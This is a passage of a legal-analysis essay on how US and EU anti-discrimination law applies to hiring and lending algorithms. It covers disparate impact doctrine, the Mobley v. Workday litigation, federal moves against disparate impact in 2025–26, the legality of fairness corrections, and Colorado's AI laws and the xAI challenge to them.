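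In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst objected that the defence that a practice is job-related may be too easy to meet. Algorithms are designed to find patterns that predict the label, so almost any model that works will look job-related. If the label is a manager's rating, and managers underrate group B, the model's success at predicting those ratings will still count in its favour. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), the legal scholar Pauline Kim likewise called disparate impact doctrine "a poor fit" for such systems.

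Yunsieg Kim and Eisler think disparate impact doctrine fits algorithms better than it fits human decisions. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together because thousands of managers had made their own decisions and there was no common practice to challenge. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, so it counts as the particular practice that plaintiffs must identify at the first step. At the second step, a company that can't explain its own model will struggle to show why the model is necessary. At the third, plaintiffs can propose dropping an input or retraining on different data and measure the result, which they can't do with a manager's judgment.

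Their argument is strong on the first and third steps. On the second, it does not fully answer Barocas and Selbst, since an employer that cannot explain its model might still justify using it by showing that the model's scores predict performance, though the label problem would remain. "The algorithm" is also not always a single practice. Karvonen and Marks found that adding a company's description of its culture to a prompt could create a racial gap, so two employers using the same language model may in effect be using different practices.

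In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) argue that when Congress passed the civil rights laws, barriers to opportunity often caused mistakes as well as disparities, so removing them could make decisions both fairer and more accurate. A model that detects the effects of past inequality may instead become more accurate as the disparity grows. Narrowing one kind of gap may also widen another, and the doctrine gives courts little guidance on which gap matters more. The paper also argues that models can sort people into groups that no law protects, such as users of a certain web browser. Only some of these groups will closely match a racial group.

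Even if the doctrine suits algorithms well, few lawsuits have succeeded, which Kim and Eisler attribute to a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and those who do know see only their own result. The EEOC did obtain a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose software automatically rejected applicants because of their age, but a rule that openly uses age is much easier to challenge than a neutral model. Kim and Eisler propose letting testers sue after submitting fictitious applications, requiring firms to report outcomes by group, and giving regulators a right to audit those outcomes.

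### Who has to look for alternatives

The third step is harder for the plaintiff than it would be for the employer. An equally accurate model that selected 490 people from group B instead of 440 would raise the employer's selection ratio from 79 to 87.5 per cent. A rejected applicant has little chance of finding such a model, but the employer may find one just by retraining its own model a few dozen times.

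In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, Pauline Kim and others therefore argue that firms should have a legal duty to search. They reason that a model can hardly be "necessary" if a reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller gap. They would make the search part of the employer's defence at the second step, so an employer that had never looked could not justify its model.

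Title VII does not expressly require employers to search for less discriminatory alternatives. It makes an employer liable for refusing an alternative, and the plaintiff has to show that the alternative exists. American lenders did search, but mostly because they expected examiners to ask about it. A duty to search would also need a limit, because even an honest search can miss the best model, as Laufer and colleagues found. It would be fairer to judge a firm by how it searched than by what it found.

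### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of these ideas is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large companies use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected from all of them. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports that some rejections came within hours, and that his résumé listed Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, which could have indicated his race.

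Title VII mainly regulates employers, and Workday is a vendor. In July 2024, the court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but allowed Mobley to argue that it had acted as an agent of the employers. It dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), Mobley may ask to restore the dismissed claims if evidence of intent emerges.

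In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) treats Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy", so the applicants share the question of whether it disadvantages older people, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it had occurred, was no reason to leave people uninformed.

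Kim and Eisler cite this ruling as evidence that an algorithm is the kind of common practice that was missing in *Wal-Mart*. But the ruling was preliminary and made under a lenient standard, and its only direct effect was that applicants could be notified and join the lawsuit.

In June 2026, the court also let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed. HR Brew's *Workday's AI lawsuit keeps spotlight on AI-powered recruiting* explains that Workday builds and maintains its software at its California headquarters, which connected the claims to the state closely enough even though some plaintiffs live elsewhere. On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability.

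Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday argues that the plaintiffs are challenging three separate features, built by two companies and trained on different data, which each customer can switch on and configure. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had used one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not.

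This last argument is weaker than it looks because the reports come from people who joined the lawsuit. Applicants who got jobs had little reason to join, so we would expect many rejections from both sets of employers. For the same reason, Mobley's 100 rejections are little evidence of how Workday's system treats any group. The plaintiffs' own figures for 2024 are 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about 13 applications per offer. The relevant question is whether older or Black applicants fared worse than otherwise similar applicants, and did so only where the features were in use.

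The evidence for that comparison is incomplete. According to Workday, the data it disclosed contain no ages, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation. The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. On 9 March 2027, it will hear arguments on whether the applicants can sue as a group.

### The federal government changes course

The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the agency relied on its own guidance about measuring the disparate impact of hiring software and later deleted that guidance.

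On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to Banks and colleagues, the order also told agencies to reconsider pending cases and existing settlements that relied on disparate impact, and to explore whether federal law could override state protections. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers programmes receiving federal money. Private plaintiffs could not take over enforcement, because a 2001 Supreme Court ruling had barred them from bringing disparate impact claims under Title VI.

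The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau followed in April 2026 with a rule on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule is now being litigated. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sided with the Bureau in an opinion of 12 June, concluding that the Act creates no disparate impact liability.

### The opinion of 9 June 2026

The Office could not make the same claim about employment, because Congress had put disparate impact into Title VII. In its opinion of 9 June, it argued instead that the EEOC's interpretation of the statute was unconstitutional. The argument runs as follows:

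1. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment by the government, not equal results.
2. Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers are always at risk of a claim.
3. The surest way to avoid a claim is to watch racial outcomes and adjust decisions to change them, which is itself racial discrimination.
4. The government may not pressure private employers into discrimination that it could not practise itself.
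5. Title VII must therefore be read, if its words allow, as a way to detect intentional discrimination rather than as a ban on unintended effects.

The last step in the Office of Legal Counsel's argument relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), in which the Supreme Court interpreted section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. Congress had amended that section in 1982 to prohibit certain discriminatory results. The Court held that it imposes liability only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office reasons that if the Court could narrow section 2 to avoid a conflict with the Constitution, Title VII must be narrowed in the same way.

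The opinion also quotes *Allen v. Milligan*, an unsigned Supreme Court decision of 2 June 2026, on resolving a tension with "our colorblind Constitution". The original sentence was about claims that an electoral map dilutes a group's votes, which the Office replaced with bracketed references to disparate impact and Title VII. The quotation shows how the current Court thinks about race, but the Court was not ruling on employment.

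The Office sets three limits on liability, one for each step of the test.

| Step | Civil Rights Act of 1991 | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes the gap | Plaintiff must support this with specific facts from the first complaint onwards |
| Justification | Employer shows job-relatedness and business necessity | Any rational way of serving a valid business purpose is enough, and common requirements are presumed job-related |
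| Alternative | Plaintiff shows an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt | Alternative must be just as effective, including in cost; if that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins |

The second limit would change the most. The Office lists aptitude tests and high school graduation among its examples of requirements presumed to be job-related. These closely resemble the two requirements the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office reconciles its view with *Griggs* by stressing the signs that Duke Power had discriminated on purpose, but the Court decided the case on the premise that nobody had proved intentional discrimination.

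The third limit could also be decisive for the employer with the screening model. If bad hires are as costly as the lender's bad loans, the model that selects 50 more people from group B would be more expensive, so the plaintiff would lose. The Office would allow a claim if an employer refused an alternative with no drawbacks, because the refusal would suggest that the employer wanted the gap. Evidence that such alternatives are easy to find could therefore matter even on the Office's reading.

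The opinion also declares two sets of EEOC regulations unlawful. The first, part of the 1978 Guidelines, requires employers to validate selection procedures that have a disparate impact. The Office counts 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation for a validation study, depending on its type. The second set encourages employers to adopt affirmative action when they find a disparate impact.

### How strong the opinion is

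Banks and colleagues reply that the opinion does not bind courts and cannot displace *Griggs* or the 1991 Act. They add that *Callais* was about drawing electoral districts and left Title VII's disparate impact provisions untouched. They also argue that looking for intent makes little sense when an AI system makes the decision, because the system has no intent of its own and its complexity makes it hard to infer what its developers intended.

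Critics can also argue from the wording and history of the 1991 Act. The Office points out that lawyers have long used "necessary" to mean merely useful or convenient. But Congress stated in the Act that one of its purposes was to codify the meaning of "business necessity" in *Griggs* and other Supreme Court decisions before *Wards Cove*. It also told courts to apply the law on alternative practices as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The Office still cites *Wards Cove* for the requirement that an alternative be equally effective. That requirement has some earlier support, because the cited passage quotes a 1988 opinion by four justices, one short of a majority.

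The claim that disparate impact liability pushes firms towards quotas is partly a prediction about behaviour, and the interviews with American lenders don't fit it well. Despite regular examinations, many lenders kept data on race away from the people who built their models, and some refused to accept any loss of performance to narrow a gap. Employers may behave differently, but if liability had made quotas the only practical option, we would expect more signs of them.

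The Office's constitutional concern is harder to dismiss. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. Banks and colleagues, who want to preserve the doctrine, think the current Court may go further. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act was perhaps Congress's clearest instruction to consider racial effects, yet it was not enough to justify race-conscious action in *Callais*, and they see no obvious reason why Title VII would be. They consider the Court a longer-lasting threat to disparate impact than the Trump administration.

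Kim and Eisler are more optimistic. They think even a narrow doctrine aimed at uncovering hidden discrimination could work well for algorithms, because a controlled test can rule out innocent explanations. Their argument is most convincing when a model reacts to a name, and less so when it relies on accurate information shaped by past discrimination. The employer would then have an innocent explanation and would usually win on the Office's reading.

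### What binds whom

The executive order and the June opinions guide federal agencies. They may lead the EEOC to drop cases, but they do not repeal a statute or prevent a private plaintiff from suing. Kim and Eisler note that a later administration can reverse such opinions. Whether disparate impact applies depends on the kind of decision and on who is enforcing the law.

| Kind of decision | Basis for a disparate impact claim | Position in December 2026 |
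|---|---|---|
| Employment: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Title VII, as amended in 1991 | Statute and *Griggs* still bind courts; the executive branch has a narrower reading |
| Employment: age | Age Discrimination in Employment Act, under a 2005 Supreme Court ruling | The June opinion does not address age |
| Housing, including mortgages | Fair Housing Act, under the 2015 ruling | The ruling stands |
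| Credit in general | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, under the Bureau's former rule | Removed from the rule in April 2026; challenged in court |
| Federally funded programmes | Agency rules under Title VI | No private claims since 2001; the Justice Department has removed its own provision |
| Government decisions challenged under the Constitution | None | Plaintiffs must prove a discriminatory purpose |

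State law can provide a separate basis for claims. The California claims in *Mobley* do not depend on how the federal government reads Title VII, and they may protect applicants in other states too, because the court tied them to Workday's headquarters. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which the June opinion also does not cover, because the Constitution restricts the use of age much less than the use of race.

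Private plaintiffs rarely have a regulator's access to information. Mobley's lawyers have spent more than three years in court and, according to Workday, still have no data on applicants' ages. The lender in the example could use the same model for mortgages and car loans, with each group's approval rate the same for both. A rejected mortgage applicant could rely on a Supreme Court ruling that recognises disparate impact, but a rejected car loan applicant would first have to persuade a court that the Bureau's new rule is wrong or find a state law that applies.

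## United States law on corrections that use race or sex

When an employer changes a model to narrow a gap, the applicants who lose out can also sue for disparate treatment. Title VII protects white applicants and men as much as anyone else, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court unanimously held that majority-group plaintiffs do not need stronger evidence than others.

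In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim noted that no court had yet ruled on a correction to a predictive model. Lawyers therefore reason from older cases about job tests, training programmes and university admissions.

### The ban on adjusted test scores

In the 1980s, public employment offices used a general ability test, the GATB, to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. Minority applicants scored substantially lower on average, so many offices ranked applicants only against others of the same racial group, a practice that became known as race-norming.

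Suppose the employer in the previous section did the same with its screening model. An applicant in group A who scores 50 per cent and an applicant in group B who scores 30 per cent each do better than 44 per cent of their own group, so ranking within groups puts both at the 44th percentile. If the employer accepted everyone from that percentile up, it would select the same 560 people from each group as it would with separate thresholds of 50 and 30 per cent.

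A National Academies committee that studied the referral system recommended keeping some form of score adjustment, partly for technical reasons and partly as social policy. Gottfredson disputed the scientific case for adjustment in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, arguing that accurate tests often produce a disparate impact and that employers can often avoid one only through racial preferences, which are disparate treatment. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion rests on much the same dilemma.

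In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also added disparate impact to Title VII, Congress made it illegal in hiring, referral and promotion to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban is in the same section of the U.S. Code (1995) that lets employers act on the results of professionally developed ability tests. It has no exception for adjustments that help a disadvantaged group.

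The ban clearly covers separate cut-offs on an aptitude test. It may not cover separate cut-offs on a model's scores because, as Kim points out, a model that reads existing information such as a résumé may not count as a "test". A model that scores a coding exercise looks more like a test. The ban does not apply to loans, but a lender with separate thresholds would still have to explain why they do not treat applicants differently by race, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids.

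### Preferences under a voluntary plan

Two older Supreme Court decisions let employers prefer members of an underrepresented group in some circumstances. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), Black workers made up 1.83 per cent of the skilled craftworkers at a Kaiser Aluminum plant and 39 per cent of the local labour force. Kaiser and the union set up a training programme and reserved half the places for Black workers until the two shares roughly matched. Brian Weber, a white worker with more seniority than some of the Black trainees, sued and lost.

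The Court reasoned that the plan served Title VII's purpose of breaking down segregation, did not require Kaiser to fire white workers or bar them from advancing, and would end once it had corrected the imbalance.

*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) extended this reasoning to sex. A California county agency had 238 skilled craft jobs, none held by a woman. It promoted Diane Joyce, who had scored 73 in an interview, over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75. The Court upheld the decision because the agency had treated sex as one factor in choosing among qualified candidates and had no fixed quota.

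These decisions would give the employer with the screening model limited help, because they depend on who already works for the employer, whereas the 12-point gap is between groups of applicants. If group B is already well represented in the workforce, the employer has no imbalance to correct, however large the model's gap. Both decisions predate the 1991 ban, so they do not establish that an employer with a valid plan may adjust test scores. Because they interpret Title VII, they offer lenders little protection.

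### Changing the rules after seeing the results

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned a promotion exam that the city of New Haven gave its firefighters. The city threw out the results because they would have produced a nearly all-white group of new officers, and it feared that minority firefighters would sue. Firefighters who had done well on the exam then sued the city.

The Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that using the exam would make it liable for disparate impact. A racial gap in the results was not enough, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exam was not job-related or that the city had refused a better alternative.

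Kim reads *Ricci* narrowly. The Court stressed that candidates had spent time and money preparing for an exam the city had promised to use. It also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. On this reading, an employer may compare several models on old records and choose the one with the smallest racial gap, because future applicants have no claim to a particular model. It takes a much bigger risk if it scores current applicants and then runs a different model on the same people because it dislikes the racial make-up of the shortlist.

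An earlier appeals court decision, *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), was more permissive. The county counted only some sections of a police exam, which it chose to reduce the racial gap in scores while still predicting job performance. The court allowed this because the county scored every candidate the same way. But the county chose the sections after candidates had taken the exam, so it is uncertain how much of *Hayden* is still good law after *Ricci*.

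### The 2023 admissions ruling

The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause restricts governments but not private companies. If a government classifies people by race, courts apply "strict scrutiny", which means the government must have a compelling purpose and use race no more than that purpose requires. The test for classifications by sex is less demanding, so a public agency may have more room to correct a gap between men and women.

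For two decades, universities could satisfy strict scrutiny by considering race as one factor among many to obtain a diverse student body. *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) effectively ended this. The Supreme Court found that the universities' goals were too vague for courts to measure, that their programmes relied on stereotypes and had no end point, and that favouring some applicants necessarily disadvantaged others because places were limited. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life.

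The 2023 ruling weakens one defence of using race in a model. A public agency could previously compare a model that used race as one input among hundreds to an admissions officer who considered race alongside everything else, but that comparison now counts against the agency.

But the Court did not interpret Title VII, overrule *Weber* and *Johnson*, or rule on policies that pursue diversity without classifying individuals. It still accepted that a government may use race to remedy specific, identified acts of illegal discrimination.

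### Is a correction a preference?

Legal scholars disagree about where the legal analysis should start. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang argued in 2020 that corrections using race, such as different cut-offs for Black and white loan applicants, carry serious risks under the Equal Protection Clause. They looked for a defence in cases about government contracts, especially *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), where the Supreme Court struck down a city's quota for minority-owned subcontractors because the city had not shown that it was remedying identified discrimination. Ho and Xiang concluded that an agency could justify a correction by measuring how much its own past discrimination had contributed to a gap between groups, then correcting for that amount.

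This defence holds up better under the 2023 ruling than an appeal to diversity does. But an agency that finds a 12-point gap in its own decisions may be unable to tell whether its past discrimination caused two points of the gap or ten. Kim adds that agencies will be reluctant to gather the evidence because it would expose them to lawsuits.

Also in 2020, Jason Bent considered private employers and thought that training a model under a racial fairness constraint is probably disparate treatment. Bent thought the most promising defence is to present the training as a voluntary plan under *Weber*. That defence would work only for an employer with a clear imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs.

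Kim objects that these scholars concede too much, because we should ask whether a correction discriminates at all before asking whether affirmative action law excuses it. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, an employer had advertised a job nationally to attract a more diverse pool, and a male candidate complained that this had hurt his chances. A federal appeals court held that having to compete with more qualified people was not a harm the law recognised.

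If Kim is right, an employer that removes a biased input does not have to justify doing so. If Bent is right about most corrections, the employer may need a formal plan and evidence of segregation, and its lawyers may advise it to keep the input.

### Corrections from data to decision

Kim applies this approach to five kinds of correction. The first is fixing the data. Suppose an employer finds that supervisors gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive white colleagues. It can drop the ratings from its training records without discriminating against white applicants, who have no right to the advantage the ratings gave them. Collecting more records about an underrepresented group is similar.

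The second is changing the label, as the health-care researchers did when they replaced cost with illness as the outcome to predict. The change affects everyone, and no individual decision depends on the person's race.

The third is equalising selection rates by using separate cut-offs or adjusting scores. Kim thinks this is probably unlawful even where the 1991 ban does not apply, because courts are especially hostile to quotas.

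The fourth is using race in training but not in deciding cases. Reweighing and Agarwal and colleagues' training penalty can both work this way. Many vendors of hiring software advertise this method, which appeals to the same intuition that leads lenders to keep race data from the people who build their models. Kim thinks the distinction between training and deciding cases is too simple a test of legality. A company could use race in training to find proxies and then use them to exclude Black applicants, which would plainly be illegal.

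When an employer changes a model to reduce a racial gap, Kim expects the legal outcome to depend on the employer's reasons. An employer that removes an irrelevant high school activity from the inputs can explain why the activity should not count, but if it lets software delete inputs until the gap disappears, its only reason may be to close the racial gap.

This distinction makes the training penalty harder to defend, because it penalizes the model for approving people in one group. The distinction is more favorable to an employer that searches among equally accurate models, since the employer can argue that each was a reasonable choice. No court has considered either argument.

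### Race as an input

The fifth correction is giving the finished model each person's race, and here Kim goes furthest beyond accepted law. Suppose 30 per cent of defendants with stable housing reoffend, whatever their race. Among those with unstable housing, the rate is 50 per cent for white defendants and 30 per cent for Black defendants. If equal numbers of white and Black defendants have unstable housing, a model that doesn't use race will score all of them at 40 per cent, ten points too high for the Black defendants and ten too low for the white ones. A model that uses race can score everyone correctly.

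Kim argues that such a model does not sort people by race, because race only changes the weight of another input and has no uniform effect on either group. But a white defendant with unstable housing would score 30 instead of 50 if his race were entered as Black. Race is therefore a cause of his score under the "but-for" test that the Supreme Court described in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020).

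Kim replies that this test suits human decision-makers but not algorithms. The right comparison is with the model the designers would have built if they had ignored race, but nobody knows what that model would be. Even removing one person from the training data can change the prediction for someone else.

The reply works better for corrections in training, where the only way to find out how race affected a decision is to imagine another model. If race is an input, an opposing expert can rerun the model with a different race. Employment plaintiffs can also rely on Title VII's rule that an employer is liable if race was a "motivating factor" in a decision, even when other factors contributed. A designer who added race on purpose would have trouble denying that it was a motivating factor.

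### Neutral rules with a racial aim

An employer or agency can also look at racial outcomes and then choose a rule that applies to everyone the same way. According to Kim, Hellman argues that collecting racial data is not disparate treatment, even if it reveals a gap and leads to a new policy, because those consequences are too remote. Courts have used similar reasoning to allow questions about race on the census.

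Conservative justices have also accepted neutral rules with a racial aim. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in 2007 that school boards could choose sites for new schools and draw attendance zones with the racial make-up of neighbourhoods in mind. In *Croson*, Justice Scalia suggested that a state could help previously excluded contractors by favouring small or new businesses.

A more recent case tested how far this goes after Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped the entrance exam for a selective high school and reserved places for pupils from each middle school. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73 to 54 per cent. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting, which leaves the question open in the rest of the country.

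Like the county, a lender that prefers the less discriminatory of two models chooses a neutral rule because of its effect on groups. The reasoning in the Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion would cast doubt on that choice.

### Colorado's first AI law

In *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the Colorado General Assembly tried to require companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The bill defined this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. It also protected some of the companies' efforts to prevent such discrimination.

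The definition had two exemptions for corrections. One covered a company's own testing to find, reduce or prevent discrimination. The other covered using a system for the sole purpose of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

It is unclear how much the second exemption allowed. If "expanding a pool" means encouraging more people to apply, it resembles the recruitment that the court permitted in *Duffy*. But a bank expands its pool of customers whenever it approves more loans, so it might have claimed that the exemption let it use a lower threshold for one group. Even then, the bank would have been exempt only from Colorado's AI law and would still have had to obey federal civil rights law.

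The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Both the governor and the attorney general had expressed reservations about the law.

### xAI v. Weiser

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the language model Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) lists six constitutional claims based on the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. The company argued that the law would force it to stop pursuing objective truth and to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also argued that the diversity exemption wrote discrimination into law.

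The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. The Justice Department (2026) made two equal protection arguments. The first was that a duty to prevent unintended disparate impact makes companies discriminate, because companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems to eliminate gaps until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance" (quoted by the Clearinghouse). The second was that the exemption authorised discrimination in favour of some groups.

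According to Rocky Mountain Voice, the complaint used the 2023 admissions ruling and *Croson* to argue that Colorado could not claim to be remedying past discrimination, because there was no evidence that the state or AI companies had intentionally discriminated. Ho and Xiang had hoped agencies could meet this same requirement of specific evidence.

The department's objection to the exemption is stronger than its objection to the duty of care, at least if the exemption covers selection as well as recruitment. The law did not require equal outcomes or set a target ratio, and it presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if the company followed the law's requirements and the attorney general's rules. A company could have complied by improving its data or label. The government's position has changed since 2022, when its settlement with Meta led to a correction based on estimates of race.

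No judge has ruled on these arguments. On 27 April, the court approved an agreement to pause the case. The attorney general may not enforce the law, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, for conduct that occurs before 14 days have passed since the court's ruling on a preliminary injunction. xAI must request that injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, updated on 16 November, shows no such request.

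### The replacement law

Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It does not define algorithmic discrimination, so the diversity exemption is gone too. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that the new law also drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments.

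The remaining provisions mostly give individuals rights. A company must tell people before it uses automated technology to help make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain what part the technology played. The person can then correct wrong information and ask for a review by a human who has the authority to overrule the system and does not simply accept its output. The company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

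The new law leaves other civil rights laws in place, so discrimination by algorithm is still unlawful. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the new law voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the technology. A vendor and an employer therefore cannot agree in advance that one of them will bear all the risk.

EPIC, a privacy organisation, thinks the change may leave xAI with little to sue over, but the case is still open and the pause covers the new law. The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that a hearing on the draft was due on 26 October. If he adopts the rules on 1 January, xAI will have until 29 January to ask for an injunction. By then the law will have been in effect for four weeks, but nobody will have been able to enforce it.

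### The claim that corrections falsify outputs

The federal campaign against state AI laws goes beyond this case. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump objected that Colorado's law might force models to produce false results to avoid affecting protected groups differently. The order also set up an AI Litigation Task Force, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* notes. The administration still needs the courts or Congress to overturn a state law.

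The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, took up the same idea on 1 July 2026. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the agency's proposed policy would treat some training against discriminatory answers as a possible violation of consumer law. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* adds that the warning also covers companies that "alter or steer" outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) argues in response that the government may not decide what is true.

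Some corrections make outputs less accurate. Reweighing raised the score of certain applicants in group B from 50 to 60 per cent, although only half of them would repay. A lender that presented 60 per cent as their chance of repayment would be misstating it.

Other corrections do not falsify a prediction. Separate thresholds leave every score unchanged and affect only what the lender does with it, though they may be illegal for other reasons. Changing the health-care label from cost to illness made the scores a better measure of what hospitals wanted to know. Whether a correction distorts an output therefore depends on what the output is supposed to describe, and a general rule against altering outputs would not account for this.

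### Legal risk by type of correction

The table covers corrections meant to help a disadvantaged group. "Settled" means a statute or a Supreme Court decision largely answers the question, or hardly anyone contests the answer.

| Correction | Legal risk in December 2026 | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring outcomes by race or sex | Low | Settled | Collecting data does not decide anyone's case |
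| Removing inaccurate data or predicting a better label | Low | Settled | Everyone faces the same, more accurate model |
| Choosing the model with the smallest gap before using it | Low to moderate | Disputed | *Ricci* allows fair design in advance; the administration objects to adjusting for racial outcomes |
| Using race or sex in training only | Moderate | Disputed | Nobody's own race decides their case, but the aim may be a racial result |
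| Employer's temporary preference under a voluntary plan | Moderate to high | Disputed | *Weber* and *Johnson* stand, but the current Court may narrow them |
| Giving the finished model each person's race or sex | High | Disputed | Changing only that input can change the decision |
| Separate cut-offs for loans, or for hiring models that may not be "tests" | High | Disputed | The 1991 ban may not apply, but the rule treats people differently by group |
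| Discarding a completed employment test because of its racial results | High | Settled | *Ricci* requires a strong basis in evidence |
| Government quotas by race | Very high | Settled | *Croson* and the 2023 ruling leave room only for narrow remedies |
| Adjusted scores or separate cut-offs on employment tests | Unlawful | Settled | Civil Rights Act of 1991 |

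## European and British law on discrimination and its correction

The European Union (EU) regulates discrimination mainly through directives, laws that each member state must write into its own legislation. States may give people more protection than a directive requires, but not less. A rejected applicant sues in a national court. That court can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union what a directive means, and then decides the case itself.

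### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under the directives, direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. With few exceptions, it cannot be justified. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) points out that direct discrimination requires no bad intention, so it covers more cases than disparate treatment does in the United States. Using a proxy can also count as direct discrimination if the proxy is "inseparably linked" to the characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex.

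Indirect discrimination is an apparently neutral rule or practice that would put members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a German department store gave only full-time workers access to its pension scheme, and part-time workers were disproportionately women. In *Kalliri* (2017), applicants to the Greek police had to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which ruled out most women. A practice like these is lawful only if it passes the proportionality test:

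1. It has a legitimate aim.
2. It is a suitable means of achieving that aim.
3. It is necessary, meaning that no less harmful means would do.

The claimant first has to give the court reason to presume discrimination. A statistical disparity may be enough, though Grazioso and colleagues stress that it does not prove discrimination. The burden of proof then moves to the defendant.

Suppose a European lender has the same 12-point gap as the lender in the example. Getting loans repaid is a legitimate aim, and a score that predicts repayment is a suitable means. It is harder for the lender to show that the score is necessary. If an equally accurate model would approve 490 people from group B instead of 440, the lender has to explain why it kept the old one. Under the American three-step test, the plaintiff would have to show that such a model exists.

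### Grounds and comparisons

The characteristics that the main EU equality directives protect depend on the kind of decision. In employment, they protect racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In access to goods and services, they protect only sex and racial or ethnic origin. None of them covers income or social background. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer, open list that includes property and social origin, but the Charter applies only to matters that EU law already governs. A 2023 directive on consumer loans adopts the Charter's list, and member states were due to apply it from November 2026.

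A closed list of protected characteristics misses some people a model may disadvantage, such as users of a certain web browser. It also gives weak protection to people disadvantaged by a combination of two characteristics. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a rule could not discriminate on the combined grounds of age and sexual orientation if it did not discriminate on either ground alone. A young woman would therefore struggle to bring a claim against a hiring model that disadvantages young women but shows no overall gap by sex or by age.

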